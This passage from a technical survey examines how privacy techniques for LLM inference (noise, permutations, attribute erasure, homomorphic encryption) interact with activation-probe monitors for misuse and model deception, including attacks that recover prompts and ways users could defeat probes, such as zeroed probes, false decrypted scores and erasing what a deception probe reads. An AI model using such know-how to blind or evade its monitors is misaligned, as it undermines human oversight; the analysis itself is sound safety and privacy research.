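Defenders of split inference reply that the client should run more layers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which reconstruction became much less successful with depth. It also favours a design in which the cloud receives nothing with a direct algebraic link to the vocabulary. *SpliTEE* (2026) supports the point about depth, reporting that a model trained to reconstruct prompts did worse with data from the final stage of the computation than with data from the first layer.

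Gu and colleagues increased the client's share of a three-billion-parameter model from three layers at each end to six, which lowered the attack's score from 0.95 to 0.62 on prompts and from 0.95 to 0.83 on answers. The client was then running 12 of the model's 28 layers, but a reader could still have followed much of the conversation from the recovered text.

Prompts are harder to recover from deeper layers, but the information is still there. SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, and Słowikowski and Majewski recovered their prompts from the last layer. SipIt only needs to run guesses through the same layers, so it works without an algebraic link to the vocabulary. Layers whose weights the provider doesn't know would protect the client better, but Gu and colleagues' results show that ordinary further training doesn't change the weights enough. Stronger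 changes, such as added noise or a secret transformation, can also affect what a probe detects.

### Keeping activations for monitoring

The same results create a problem for any provider that stores activations. A provider might keep them to run a new probe over past traffic after discovering a new kind of misuse, and might tell customers that it has deleted their prompts and kept only numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data-protection rules should treat them like text. They contrast this with the view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data because training turns text into abstract representations. Even if that is right about weights, the activations from a particular request contain that request in full.

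Activations take up much more storage than text. At two bytes per number, the activations from a single layer of Beam take up about two gigabytes for a session of 200,000 tokens, while the text takes up less than a megabyte. A provider that is allowed to keep the text can recompute the activations when needed. The main reason to keep activations instead would be privacy, but a full set of them offers very little privacy.

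Keeping only the last token's activations is safer, but it is hard to say how much safer. The theorem implies that these activations identify the prompt, but SipIt needs the activations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last position to future work. The theorem also assumes exact numbers, while computers round them. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with a list of 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If each number has 16 bits, there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible lists, so some prompts of that length must produce the same list. This limit does not protect short prompts, and Morris and colleagues' results with embeddings suggest that a single list can reveal a good deal about the text.

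### Keeping only the scores

A provider could instead run its probes during the request, save the scores and discard the activations. Anthropic similarly keeps its safety classifiers' results under zero data retention.

If the provider saves one rounded score per conversation, nobody can reconstruct the text from it, because a score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, while Llama's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹¹ prompts of 100 tokens. The score may still be sensitive. A high score for "asks about suicide" next to an account name reveals something serious about a person without any of their words. Someone who suspects that a user sent a particular document can also compute the document's score and check whether it matches the saved one.

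The protection weakens as the provider saves more scores. In the earlier example, activations of (3, 1) gave a score of 2 on a probe with weights (1, −1). Suppose the provider also saves the score from a second probe with weights (1, 1), which is 4. Anyone who knows both probes can then solve two equations:

h₁ − h₂ = 2  
h₁ + h₂ = 4

The solution is h = (3, 1), the original activations. For a model with 5,120 activations per token, 5,120 suitably different linear probes would reveal all of them.

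An attacker who searches token by token may need far fewer numbers. Once the attacker knows the preceding tokens, a score only has to distinguish the right next token from the other 128,000 or so. A single unrounded 32-bit score has about four billion possible values, so a saved score for every token might be enough to identify most of the text. Rounding errors and tokens with nearly equal scores would make this harder, and only an experiment would show how well it works. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes earlier work that reconstructed prompts from a richer output, the model's probabilities for the next token, which has one number for every token in the vocabulary.

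Tian and Tandon formalize how such losses accumulate. Under their definition, any output can be at most e^ε times as likely for one input as for a similar one, so a smaller ε means more privacy. If a system releases several independent outputs about the same input, their values of ε add up. One release with ε = 0.5 allows a factor of about 1.6, and ten such releases allow about 148. This guarantee applies only to deliberately randomized outputs. An ordinary probe score is not randomized, so even a single score has no such limit.

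A provider that wants to rely on scores should therefore round them and save only a few, not one for every token. This solves much of the storage problem, but the server still holds readable activations while it computes the scores, and could copy them. Keeping only scores also limits later monitoring, because the provider cannot apply a new probe to old conversations, check whether a flag was a false alarm, or show a reviewer why a score was high.

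## Adding noise to activations, rotating them or erasing attributes from them

A provider that receives activations can usually recover the text behind them, so a client may want to alter the activations before sending them. It can add random noise, apply a secret transformation that is also built into the server's copy of the model, or remove a specific attribute. Noise makes probes less accurate and text harder to recover, but in experiments, noise too weak to protect the text has often been enough to ruin the model's answers. A secret transformation keeps all the information, so someone who knows the secret can make a probe work again by transforming it to match. Erasing an attribute also removes part of anything correlated with it, which can include the property a monitor is meant to detect.

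### What noise guarantees

A client that uses noise computes its activations h, draws a list n of random numbers of the same length, and sends h + n. Local differential privacy is the standard way to state how much this hides. "Local" means that people randomise their own data before it leaves their devices, so they don't have to trust the server. A randomising procedure M has ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs:

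Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

This is the e^ε limit from Tian and Tandon's definition, applied to every pair of inputs, not just similar ones. If ε is small, the server must be almost unable to tell a merger agreement from a cake recipe. Gaussian noise satisfies a slightly weaker version, which adds a tiny constant to the right-hand side of the inequality.

The definition limits monitors as well as attackers. Let S be all the outputs that a probe would flag. A harmful request is then at most e^ε times as likely to raise a flag as any harmless one, so:

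true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

If ε is 1 for a whole request, a probe with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 2.7% of harmful requests. If ε is 3, it can catch at most 20%. Better training cannot raise these limits, because they follow from the definition.

The language model on the server works from the same numbers, so a guarantee this strong would also stop it from giving useful answers. Systems for text therefore often use a distance-based form, called metric differential privacy, in which the protection depends on how different two inputs are:

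Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here d(x, x′) is a distance, for example between the embeddings of two words. Suppose ε is 1, and "merger" is 0.5 from "acquisition" and 10 from "cake". The first pair gives a factor of 1.6, so the server can hardly tell the two words apart. The second gives a factor of about 22,000, which is almost no restriction. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SANTEXT that uses similarity in this way, replacing sensitive words with others whose embeddings are close.

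In theory, the distance-based form suits monitoring much better, because noise could hide details such as the client's name in a merger agreement and leave the topic readable. A misuse probe has to distinguish a request about nerve agents from one about baking, and it rarely matters which nerve agent the user named. But distance-based noise first blurs the differences between harmful requests and harmless ones that closely resemble them, such as a plan to break into a credit bureau and a question about how hackers once did so. These requests are already the hardest for monitors to tell apart.

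Some designers fit the noise to the model instead of starting from a formal guarantee. *Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2021) describes Shredder, an early system for image classifiers that collects patterns of noise in advance, then samples and reorders noise at run time to imitate them. Split-and-Denoise, another system that Lin and colleagues review, is for language models. The client runs the first part of the model and adds noise to the result, the server runs the rest on the noisy activations, and the client cleans up the output with a denoiser trained in advance. Because the denoising happens on the client, a probe on the server has to work with noisy activations.

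### What noise does to a probe

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of the same width, with averages 3 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.98. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the harmful average, so the probe catches 75% of harmful requests.

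Now the client adds independent Gaussian noise whose variance along the probe's direction is three times the variance within each class. The total variance becomes four times the original, so the standard deviation doubles. The class averages stay the same, so they are now only 1.5 of the new standard deviations apart.

| | Separation | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
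| Noise with three times the within-class variance | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| The same noise, with scores averaged over ten tokens | 2.6 | 0.97 | 62% |

Although its AUROC is still 0.86, the probe now misses four in five harmful requests. The last row shows that a monitor can recover much of the loss by averaging. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini averages its scores over runs of ten tokens, and averaging largely cancels independent noise. The row assumes that all ten tokens show the harm equally and that averaging reduces only the noise, not the ordinary variation between requests.

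All three rows depend on the Gaussian assumption. The last column depends on it most, because a 1% threshold lies in the tail, where real scores may not follow a Gaussian distribution. Noise added in the first layers also passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches a probe in the middle of the model, and each layer mixes information between tokens, so the noise may no longer be Gaussian or independent by then. A provider that knows how the client generates its noise could add the same kind to its own labelled examples and train a new probe on them, which would at least set the threshold correctly.

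### Whether noise protects the text

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, tested noise as a defence against an attack much like SipIt. The attack accepts a close match for each token instead of requiring an exact one, so a small amount of noise doesn't stop it. The attacker first tries the tokens that the model under attack predicts as likely, which cuts the search to about 100 candidates per token and the time to recover a 50-token prompt to about two minutes.

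In one experiment, researchers added Gaussian noise to the input embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and scored how well the text recovered by an attack overlapped with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not reduce the model's benchmark performance, and the attack scored 0.93 at the layer where it worked best. With ten times as much noise, the model kept only 5.8% of its original performance, but the attack still scored 0.91, so users would have had almost no privacy.

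Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, looked for a better compromise between usefulness and privacy by varying the amount of noise in each direction. The setting was more favourable to privacy, because the client released only the last token's activations from one layer. The attacker had to pick the true prompt out of a large set of candidates. None of the 1,536 noise settings gave both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy.

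One design that seemed to come close put the noise into 128 directions chosen to confuse the attacker most for a given loss of usefulness. On Mistral-7B this reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other noise that did equal damage to the model's predictions, although that damage was already severe. When Bell gave the attacker knowledge of the noise, the attacker could give the noisy directions little weight, and its success rate rose to 100%. A provider's probe could do the same, so noise that leaves some directions clean may do little to hinder either the attacker or the probe.

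Bell found a type of noise that held the attacker's success to 0.1% or less in all 32 combinations of model and layer, but it made the models too much less useful to be a good compromise. A model with a new architecture, trained from scratch to separate the information it needs for prediction, did better than any noise on an existing model, though it predicted text less well. Lin and colleagues, who were testing a rival method of their own, also report that several earlier systems based on noise and word replacement lost more than 30% in accuracy while attackers could still recover over half of the tokens.

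Bell and Thomas and colleagues measured how much text could be recovered and how much performance was lost. They did not measure the accuracy of safety probes, so the fall from 75% to 20% is a calculation that their experiments did not test. Their results do suggest which levels of noise matter in practice. If the noise is weak enough for the model to answer well, a probe trained on similarly noisy data will probably work too, and so will an attack that recovers the text.

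### Rotating the activations and the probe

A client can avoid this loss of usefulness by applying a transformation that can be reversed exactly, such as a rotation. In the earlier example, the request with activations (3, 1) scores 2 on the probe (1, −1). Rotating the activations by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). The old probe then computes 1×(−1) + (−1)×3 = −4 and misses the request. Rotating the probe by the same angle gives (1, 1), and 1×(−1) + 1×3 = 2, the original score.

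This also works in thousands of dimensions. For any rotation R, (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, because turning two arrows together changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them. If the secret is a transformation A that stretches as well as turns, the activations become Ah and the probe has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. As long as someone who knows the secret transforms the probe to match, every request keeps its score, so the threshold and the error rates stay the same.

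The model itself needs similar treatment, since its weights expect ordinary activations. Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, propose a system called STIP that reorders the activations with a secret permutation π. If x is the list of activations and W a matrix of weights, the user sends xπ and the server holds πᵀW in place of W. The two permutations cancel:

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

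A permutation has an advantage over a general rotation in models that use ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU treats each number separately, so reordering the numbers causes no errors, but rotating them can. For example, ReLU leaves (3, 1) unchanged, but it turns the rotated version, (−1, 3), into (0, 3), which rotates back to (3, 0) instead of (3, 1).

Yuan and colleagues use further permutations inside each layer and one more, π_c, to shuffle the output vocabulary. They prove that the user can always recover the ordinary answer:

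F_θ′(xπ)π_cᵀ = F_θ(x)

F_θ is the original model and F_θ′ is the one with reordered weights. The server does the same amount of computation for either. Like U-shaped split inference, STIP requires a round trip for every new token, but Yuan and colleagues generated 100 tokens in about three seconds over a wired connection.

*Equivariant Encryption*, from the company Nesa, applies the same idea to a wider range of models. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, define it by two conditions. Decrypting an encrypted input must return the input, and decrypting the result of a computation on encrypted data must give the same result as the ordinary computation:

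decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

Homomorphic encryption also satisfies this equation, but its security depends on well-studied mathematical problems. Equivariant Encryption relies instead on the number of possible transformations, which makes it fast. With Llama 3.1-8B, it took about 9% longer than ordinary inference for single requests and about the same time for large batches, with nearly identical outputs.

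### Who can transform the probe

Schemes of this kind differ in who knows the secret, and that decides who can monitor.

| Scheme | Who knows the transformation | Who could supply a working probe |
|---|---|---|
| STIP | The model's developer knows all of it, users know the input and output permutations, and the server knows none | The developer |
| Equivariant Encryption | The user or a trusted client | That client, or whoever runs the secure machine that transforms the model |
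| AloePri, from Lin and colleagues | The client | The client |
| GELO | Sealed hardware, which makes a new secret for every batch | The sealed hardware, which can read the original activations |

STIP is the most convenient for a provider that develops its own model and rents machines from a cloud company. The developer already sends the cloud company a reordered model and could send reordered probes with it. If the scheme were secure, the cloud company could run the probes and report their scores without being able to read the text. But the developer would have to keep the original probes secret. If the cloud company knew that a probe's weights were (0.7, −0.2, 0.4) and received (0.4, 0.7, −0.2), it could work out the permutation by matching the numbers.

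When the user holds the secret, misuse monitoring depends on the cooperation of the people it is meant to catch. An attacker asked to transform the provider's probe could return a list of zeros, which would make every request score zero. Deception monitoring is more promising, because an honest user wants to know whether the model is misleading them and so has reason to transform the probe correctly. If a law firm held the secret for all its lawyers, its security team could run both kinds of monitoring without involving the provider.

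If the transformation stays fixed, a server could train its own probe without being told the secret. It could submit labelled prompts as an ordinary user, collect the transformed activations and fit new weights to them. But ordinary STIP users receive the input permutation, so posing as one would also let the server decode the data of everyone else who shares that permutation. Yuan and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest giving users separate copies of the model with different permutations.

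In *GELO*, the server cannot do this because the secret never repeats. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, mix the activations of different tokens, often from several users, instead of transforming the numbers within each token. Sealed hardware holds a table H with one row per token and multiplies it by a fresh random matrix A. An ordinary graphics processor multiplies the mixture by the model's weights W, and the sealed hardware reverses the mixing:

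A⁻¹((AH)W) = HW

Replacing W with a probe's weights w gives the correct scores in the same way, but only the sealed hardware can unmix them. Mixing and unmixing added 20–30% to the computation in a controlled test. Moving data back and forth took much longer in an unoptimised prototype.

### Breaking the permutations

The claim that permutations keep text private rests mostly on the number of possible permutations. Yuan and colleagues point out that a server guessing the permutation π has one chance in d!, where d is the number of activations per token (4,096 for one of the Llama models they tested). *PermLLM* (2024), which combines permutations with encrypted computation, similarly argues that its attention scores have more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders. It concedes that the method has no information-theoretic proof of security, and notes that a permutation leaves the set of numbers unchanged,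 so an attacker with exponential computing power could try every possible input and compare the sets.

Thomas and colleagues found a way to do this without exponential computing power. Their attacker sorts the numbers before comparing them. The activations (3, 1) and the reordered (1, 3) both become (1, 3) when sorted, so the attacker can compare them without knowing which of the many possible permutations was used. The attacker also searches one token at a time, which keeps the work manageable, as it does for SipIt.

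Shuffling the order of the tokens as well does not help much. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so exactly one list in the shuffled set depends on a single token. The attacker finds that list first, then the one that depends on that token and one more, and continues this way through the prompt. With both kinds of shuffling, and a different reordering for each token, the attack perfectly recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of 1,000 test prompts on Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer, and between 97.6% and 98.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Most prompts had at most 50 tokens, but small tests with more than 200 gave similar results.

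STIP adds an obstacle to the attack by never giving the server the embedding table, which turns tokens into their first activations. In many models, however, that table is the transpose of the output layer, and the server has a reordered copy of it. If the two don't share weights, Thomas and colleagues say the server can collect embeddings from repeated requests and use those as its vocabulary.

Yuan and colleagues also offered a statistical argument based on distance correlation, which measures how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. They cited a theorem that a randomly permuted linear transformation has, on average, no higher distance correlation with the input than a random projection to one number. Thomas and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the argument for three reasons. First, one number per token may be enough to identify the token, as the earlier discussion of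 saved scores also suggested. Second, they prove that a pair of variables with a lower distance correlation can be easier to reconstruct than a pair with a higher one. Third, the theorem treats inputs separately, while the attack exploits how each token's activations depend on earlier tokens.

Publicly available weights make the secret reordering π easier to recover. Belikov and Fedotov note that a server with the original W and the reordered W′ can solve W′ = πᵀW for π directly. Even the weights that STIP uses for normalising activations would reveal π, because STIP only reorders them and the server could match them one by one. Yuan and colleagues built their own two services by training open models further, which would change the weights somewhat, but probably not enough to prevent approximate matching.

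Yuan and colleagues had proposed changing the permutations periodically, or even for every request. This helps against a server that has learned one permutation from a known prompt, but not against sorting, which gives the same result for all permutations. Nesa's undated documentation, *Practical Approach*, still bases the security of Equivariant Encryption on the difficulty of searching through as many as 128,000! permutations of a vocabulary. It lists brute force, hill-climbing and scoring by a language model as attacks that are infeasible in practice, but does not list sorting activations or matching them against candidate tokens. *DeepInvert* (2026) warns that permuting a vocabulary gives limited protection on its own, because an attacker can often match the permuted embeddings to public ones.

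Lin and colleagues give a more substantial answer with AloePri. The client permutes the vocabulary, adds noise to the weights that represent individual tokens, and multiplies the model's weights by secret matrices that cancel during the computation. Because these matrices mix the numbers together, sorting does not undo them. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, AloePri lost between 0% and 3.5% in accuracy. Lin and colleagues tried several attacks, which recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. The client needs the original weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret could not offer AloePri in this form. Lin and colleagues say they aim for adjustable security against attackers with limited means, not a guarantee against the worst case.

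Combining permutation with noise is another possible repair. In the Gemma tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the attack's score to 0.07 when the activations were also permuted, without hurting performance. Sorting scrambles the noise along with the activations, so small disturbances disrupt the comparison much more. Thomas and colleagues called this result necessary for security but not sufficient. *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of their work, reports that the attack remains effective against various defences based on permutation and noise, and proposes a different system, Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several machines.

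Attackers have since targeted schemes that do more than shuffle. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which protects a model's stored keys and values with shuffling, secret mixing matrices and an added marker. The attacker uses prompts with repeated content, which shuffling leaves unchanged, and can reuse what they learn across requests. AloePri also keeps its secret matrices fixed between requests, so its low recovery rates may not hold against attacks of this kind.

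These failures matter to overseers as well as users. A provider that can break a permutation scheme can recover the prompt, run it through the ordinary model and apply any probe. The user would wrongly believe that monitoring required someone's consent.

### Erasing one attribute

Erasure is meant to hide less than noise or a secret transformation. A client might let the server read a request's topic but want to hide the user's gender, nationality or occupation.

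One approach is adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the activations, while the main model learns to do its task and make the adversary fail. The main model's training minimises:

task error − λ × adversary's error

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. The method can remove nonlinear traces of the attribute, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain, since a stronger adversary trained afterwards may still recover it.

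Linear concept erasure does give a guarantee, of a limited kind. The method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the activations as little as possible while making the attribute useless to linear probes. In the simplest case, where activations vary equally and independently in every direction, it works as follows. Let u be the direction from the average activations of one group to those of the other, scaled to length 1, and let m be the average over everyone. Each list of activations h becomes:

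h′ = h − (u·(h − m))u

Both groups now have the same average, and a linear probe trained to predict the attribute can do no better than one that gives every request the same score. LEACE first rescales real activations to even out their variation, then removes the direction and reverses the rescaling.

A monitor loses accuracy when the property it detects lies partly along u. Suppose a client erases whether the user works in chemistry, which is encoded entirely in the first of two activations. Requests for help with chemical weapons tend to come from people who write like chemists, so harmful and harmless requests differ on average by 2.4 in the first activation and by 1.8 in the second. If each activation has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the separation is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3, as in the noise example, and the best probe catches 75% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate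 of 1%. Erasure leaves only the difference of 1.8, so under the same Gaussian assumption the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and the probe catches only 30% of harmful requests at that false-positive rate.

Retraining cannot recover the lost part from these activations, because LEACE removes everything along u, whichever property it came from. The correlation only has to exist in the data used to fit the eraser. If most of the hostile requests in that data were in Russian, erasing the language would also remove some of the signal for hostility, even if the two were unrelated in the service's ordinary traffic.

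Erasing an unrelated attribute should do very little harm. A yes-or-no attribute takes up one direction, and two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1.4%. Because erasure removes so little, it hardly protects the text. An attacker can apply the same erasure to each guess at the prompt and compare the numbers that remain. If the prompt mentions "my chemistry lab", recovering it reveals the user's occupation even if that attribute was erased.

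Mireshghallah and colleagues tested a more aggressive system called Cloak, which removes the parts of an image that a task does not need. It learns how much noise it can add to each part before a classifier makes mistakes, then replaces the parts that tolerate the most noise with constants. Across three image datasets, Cloak reduced the mutual information between the original images and what the server received by 85%, while accuracy fell by 1.4%. When the task was to detect smiles, adversaries could no longer reliably infer hair colour or whether the person wore glasses.

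Like those adversaries, a safety probe tries to read something that the service may not need. A general-purpose language model cannot give detailed instructions for an attack unless its activations represent what the user asked for. Any alteration that keeps the model useful to attackers must therefore keep some evidence of misuse, although perhaps not where a probe trained before the alteration looks for it. Evidence of deception is easier to erase. A model can produce the same false sentence whether or not its activations also represent that the sentence is false, so erasure could remove exactly what a deception probe reads without changing the answer.

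## Encrypted computation, and monitors that run inside it

Homomorphic encryption gives users much stronger privacy than noise or secret transformations, because the server can run the model on a prompt but cannot test guesses about it. It is also far slower. In November 2026 the company Belfort released a chatbot that runs a small model this way, at about two tokens per second. A linear probe can run under the same encryption with little extra computation, but its score is also encrypted, and normally only the user can decrypt it. Several methods can let an overseer read the score and nothing else, but most have worked only on tasks much smaller than running a language model, or remain designs.

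### How a server computes on encrypted numbers

Suppose a client wants a server to compute a probe's score without learning the activations. In the simplified scheme below, all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The client's secret key is s = 5. To encrypt a number m, the client picks a random number a and sends a pair of numbers, the ciphertext:

(m − a×s, a)

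To decrypt it, the client multiplies the second part by s and adds the first.

The activations in the earlier examples were (3, 1). With a = 7, the number 3 becomes (69, 7), because 3 − 35 = −32 and −32 + 101 = 69. With a = 4, the number 1 becomes (82, 4). For the probe (1, −1), the server subtracts the second ciphertext from the first, part by part, which gives (88, 3). The client decrypts this as 88 + 3×5 = 103, which is 2 modulo 101. This is the correct score, and the server computed it without learning 3, 1 or 2.

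The random numbers also defeat attacks like SipIt. If the client encrypts 3 again with a = 20, it gets a different ciphertext, (4, 20), so the server cannot check a guess by looking for a match. In this simple version, anyone who knows one of the encrypted numbers can solve for s. Real schemes use much longer keys and add a small random error to each ciphertext, which makes the equations very hard to solve.

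Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which computes approximately on real numbers. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that a CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, and that the server can add lists, multiply them entry by entry, and rotate them, which shifts every number along. To score the activations (3, 1), the server multiplies them by (1, −1) to get (3, −1), rotates a copy to get (−1, 3), and adds the two to get (2, 2). With 4,096 activations, the server needs only 12 rounds of rotating and adding, because each round doubles the number of products in every sum.

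Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, run a whole language model, Llama-3-8B, in this way:

1. The client cuts the prompt into tokens, looks up the first list of numbers for each and encrypts them. It also sends the server evaluation keys, which allow the server to multiply and rotate ciphertexts but not to decrypt them.
2. The server runs all 32 layers on the ciphertexts, using its ordinary, unencrypted weights.
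3. The server returns an encrypted result, and the client decrypts it.

The server can write a longer answer by feeding each encrypted token back into the model as input for the next one. This doesn't involve the client, whereas U-shaped split inference needs a round trip between client and server for every token.

### Why softmax and GELU are expensive

The server can only add, multiply and rotate, but every layer of a language model contains non-linear steps. Softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1, which requires exponentials and a division. GELU, used in GPT-2, multiplies each number by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the number grows. Llama models use a similar function called SiLU.

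The usual solution is to replace each function with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication, but the approximation is accurate only over a limited range. For the exponential function, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gives 2.67 at x = 1, close to the true value of 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Covering a wider range takes more terms. Fan and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the highest power needed grows in proportion to the width of the range.

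Language models make this worse because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest, and the polynomial has to cover those too. Fan and colleagues use two remedies from earlier work. They put fixed, public tokens before the prompt to keep the range of later activations steadier, and they rotate the activations so that a large value in one position spreads over many. They then use sample text to set each range, and add a safety margin. A prompt with unusual activations could still fall outside the range, which could make both the answer and a monitor's score wrong.

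A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server must refresh it, a slow operation called bootstrapping. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has 17 levels of multiplication available after each refresh. Its polynomial for SiLU includes the 127th power, which takes at least seven levels because each multiplication can at most double the power.

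Another family of schemes, TFHE, evaluates non-linear functions with lookup tables instead, but the tables alone are not precise enough for the non-linear layers of language models. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster and more precise version for these layers.

### From GPT-2 to an encrypted chatbot

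De Castro, Escudero and colleagues presented an encrypted version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *EncryptedLLM* (ICML 2025). One pass through the model ran more than 200 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary processor. Researchers have since worked with Llama models with eight billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

Memory was one of the main obstacles. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that encrypted inference with Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes, largely because the server must convert the weights into a bulky format before multiplying them with ciphertexts. They reduced the requirement about a hundredfold by exploiting repetition in that format. Their system then processed a 128-token prompt in 43 seconds on eight GPUs, about 2,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it takes without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues,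 2026) automated the division of work between processors and halved the time for a prompt of the same length.

Belfort's chatbot, Bel-0, is the first such system that anyone can try online. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it starts answering in under five seconds.

| System | Model | Nvidia processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s to process 128 tokens |
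| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s to process 128 tokens |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 43 s to process 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s to process 128 tokens |
| Belfort | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | Under 5 s to start answering, then about 2 tokens per second |

De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says Bel-0 is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. At the start of an answer, it looks only about four times as fast as the best result from You and colleagues, although the hardware differs. Comparisons between academic systems are also rough. *Cachemir* (2026), for example, estimates the running times of competing systems from operation counts instead of measuring them.

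According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, the Bel-0 preview handles one request at a time, with at most 128 tokens in the prompt and 513 in the prompt and answer together. It cannot continue a conversation. More seriously, all users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it. The claim in De Poorter's announcement that only the user holds the key is therefore not true of the preview. Belfort tells visitors to the chatbot not to submit real sensitive data.

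The shared key saves storage, because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key. Some testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans individual keys for later releases. It also plans models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Even with individual keys, Bel-0 would not prove that the server ran the right computation. Belfort acknowledges that the server could run a different model and return a validly encrypted answer. Ordinary AI services don't offer such a proof either.

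The current system limits prompts to 128 tokens, so a law firm can't use it to summarise merger agreements. Sealed hardware runs much larger models at nearly normal speed, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### What the host still learns

Encryption hides the content of a request but not the fact that someone made it. The operator of Belfort's server can see when a request arrives, the network address it comes from and its size. A commercial operator would also know which account to bill. Jayashankar and colleagues say their encryption also doesn't hide the choice of model or the number of tokens in the answer.

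Padding can hide the lengths of inputs and answers. Min and colleagues pad every input to 2,048 tokens and generate 200 tokens for every answer, so a one-line question looks the same as a long one, but the server does the full amount of work every time. The server cannot see the token that marks the end of an answer, so without padding the client has to tell it when to stop, which reveals the answer's length.

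Evaluation keys also make users recognisable. The server has to use the evaluation keys that match the user's secret key, so it can link all requests made with the same key even if they arrive from different network addresses. This reduces anonymity, but it helps an overseer limit how often one user can probe the system for weaknesses.

### A probe whose score only the user can read

A linear probe is one of the easiest things to compute under encryption. It takes one multiplication by known weights, followed by rotations and additions, while the model around it needs thousands of harder operations. A nonlinear monitor takes more computation. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a three-layer network that detects credit-card fraud from 82 numbers. The network takes about 2 seconds to run encrypted on one thread of an ordinary processor, compared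 with 0.5 milliseconds unencrypted.

Under encryption, comparing a score with a threshold is much harder than computing the score. The output of a comparison jumps suddenly, and polynomials approximate jumps badly. Min and colleagues use three polynomials in succession, which together need at least 14 of their 17 levels of multiplication, while a linear score needs one. This difficulty affects which probes are practical. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini takes the highest of many averages, and finding the highest requires repeated comparisons. A plain average takes little computation under encryption, but it missed nearly all attacks hidden in long prompts.

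The score is encrypted with the user's key, so in misuse monitoring only the user under suspicion can read it. The provider could ask the user to decrypt the score and send it back, but an attacker would report a false score that looks harmless.

Even an honest user can expose the secret key by sharing a decrypted result. In the simplified scheme, the server holds the ciphertext (88, 3). If the client reports the decrypted result, 2, the server can solve 88 + 3s = 2 modulo 101 and find the secret key, s = 5. CKKS has a similar weakness because a decrypted result contains traces of the encryption error, so the client should add noise before sharing it.

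Deception monitoring suits this arrangement better because it is meant to protect the user, who can decrypt the score. A provider could return an encrypted deception score with each answer, and the user's software could display a warning. The provider would then not learn about its model's failures unless users reported them.

### A filter that blocks without informing the server

An encrypted monitor can still affect what the user receives. Min and colleagues built a system in which a filter produces an encrypted decision g, equal to 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. The server combines the model's answer Y with a prepared refusal R:

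Z = g×Y + (1 − g)×R + noise

The user decrypts the answer if g is 1 and the refusal if g is 0. The server does the same arithmetic in both cases and never learns which one it sent.

The noise is needed because g is only approximate. With g = 0.01, a blocked answer would remain at 1% strength, and a user could read it from the decrypted numbers. The noise is stronger than this remnant but almost disappears when g is close to 1, so it does not damage permitted answers.

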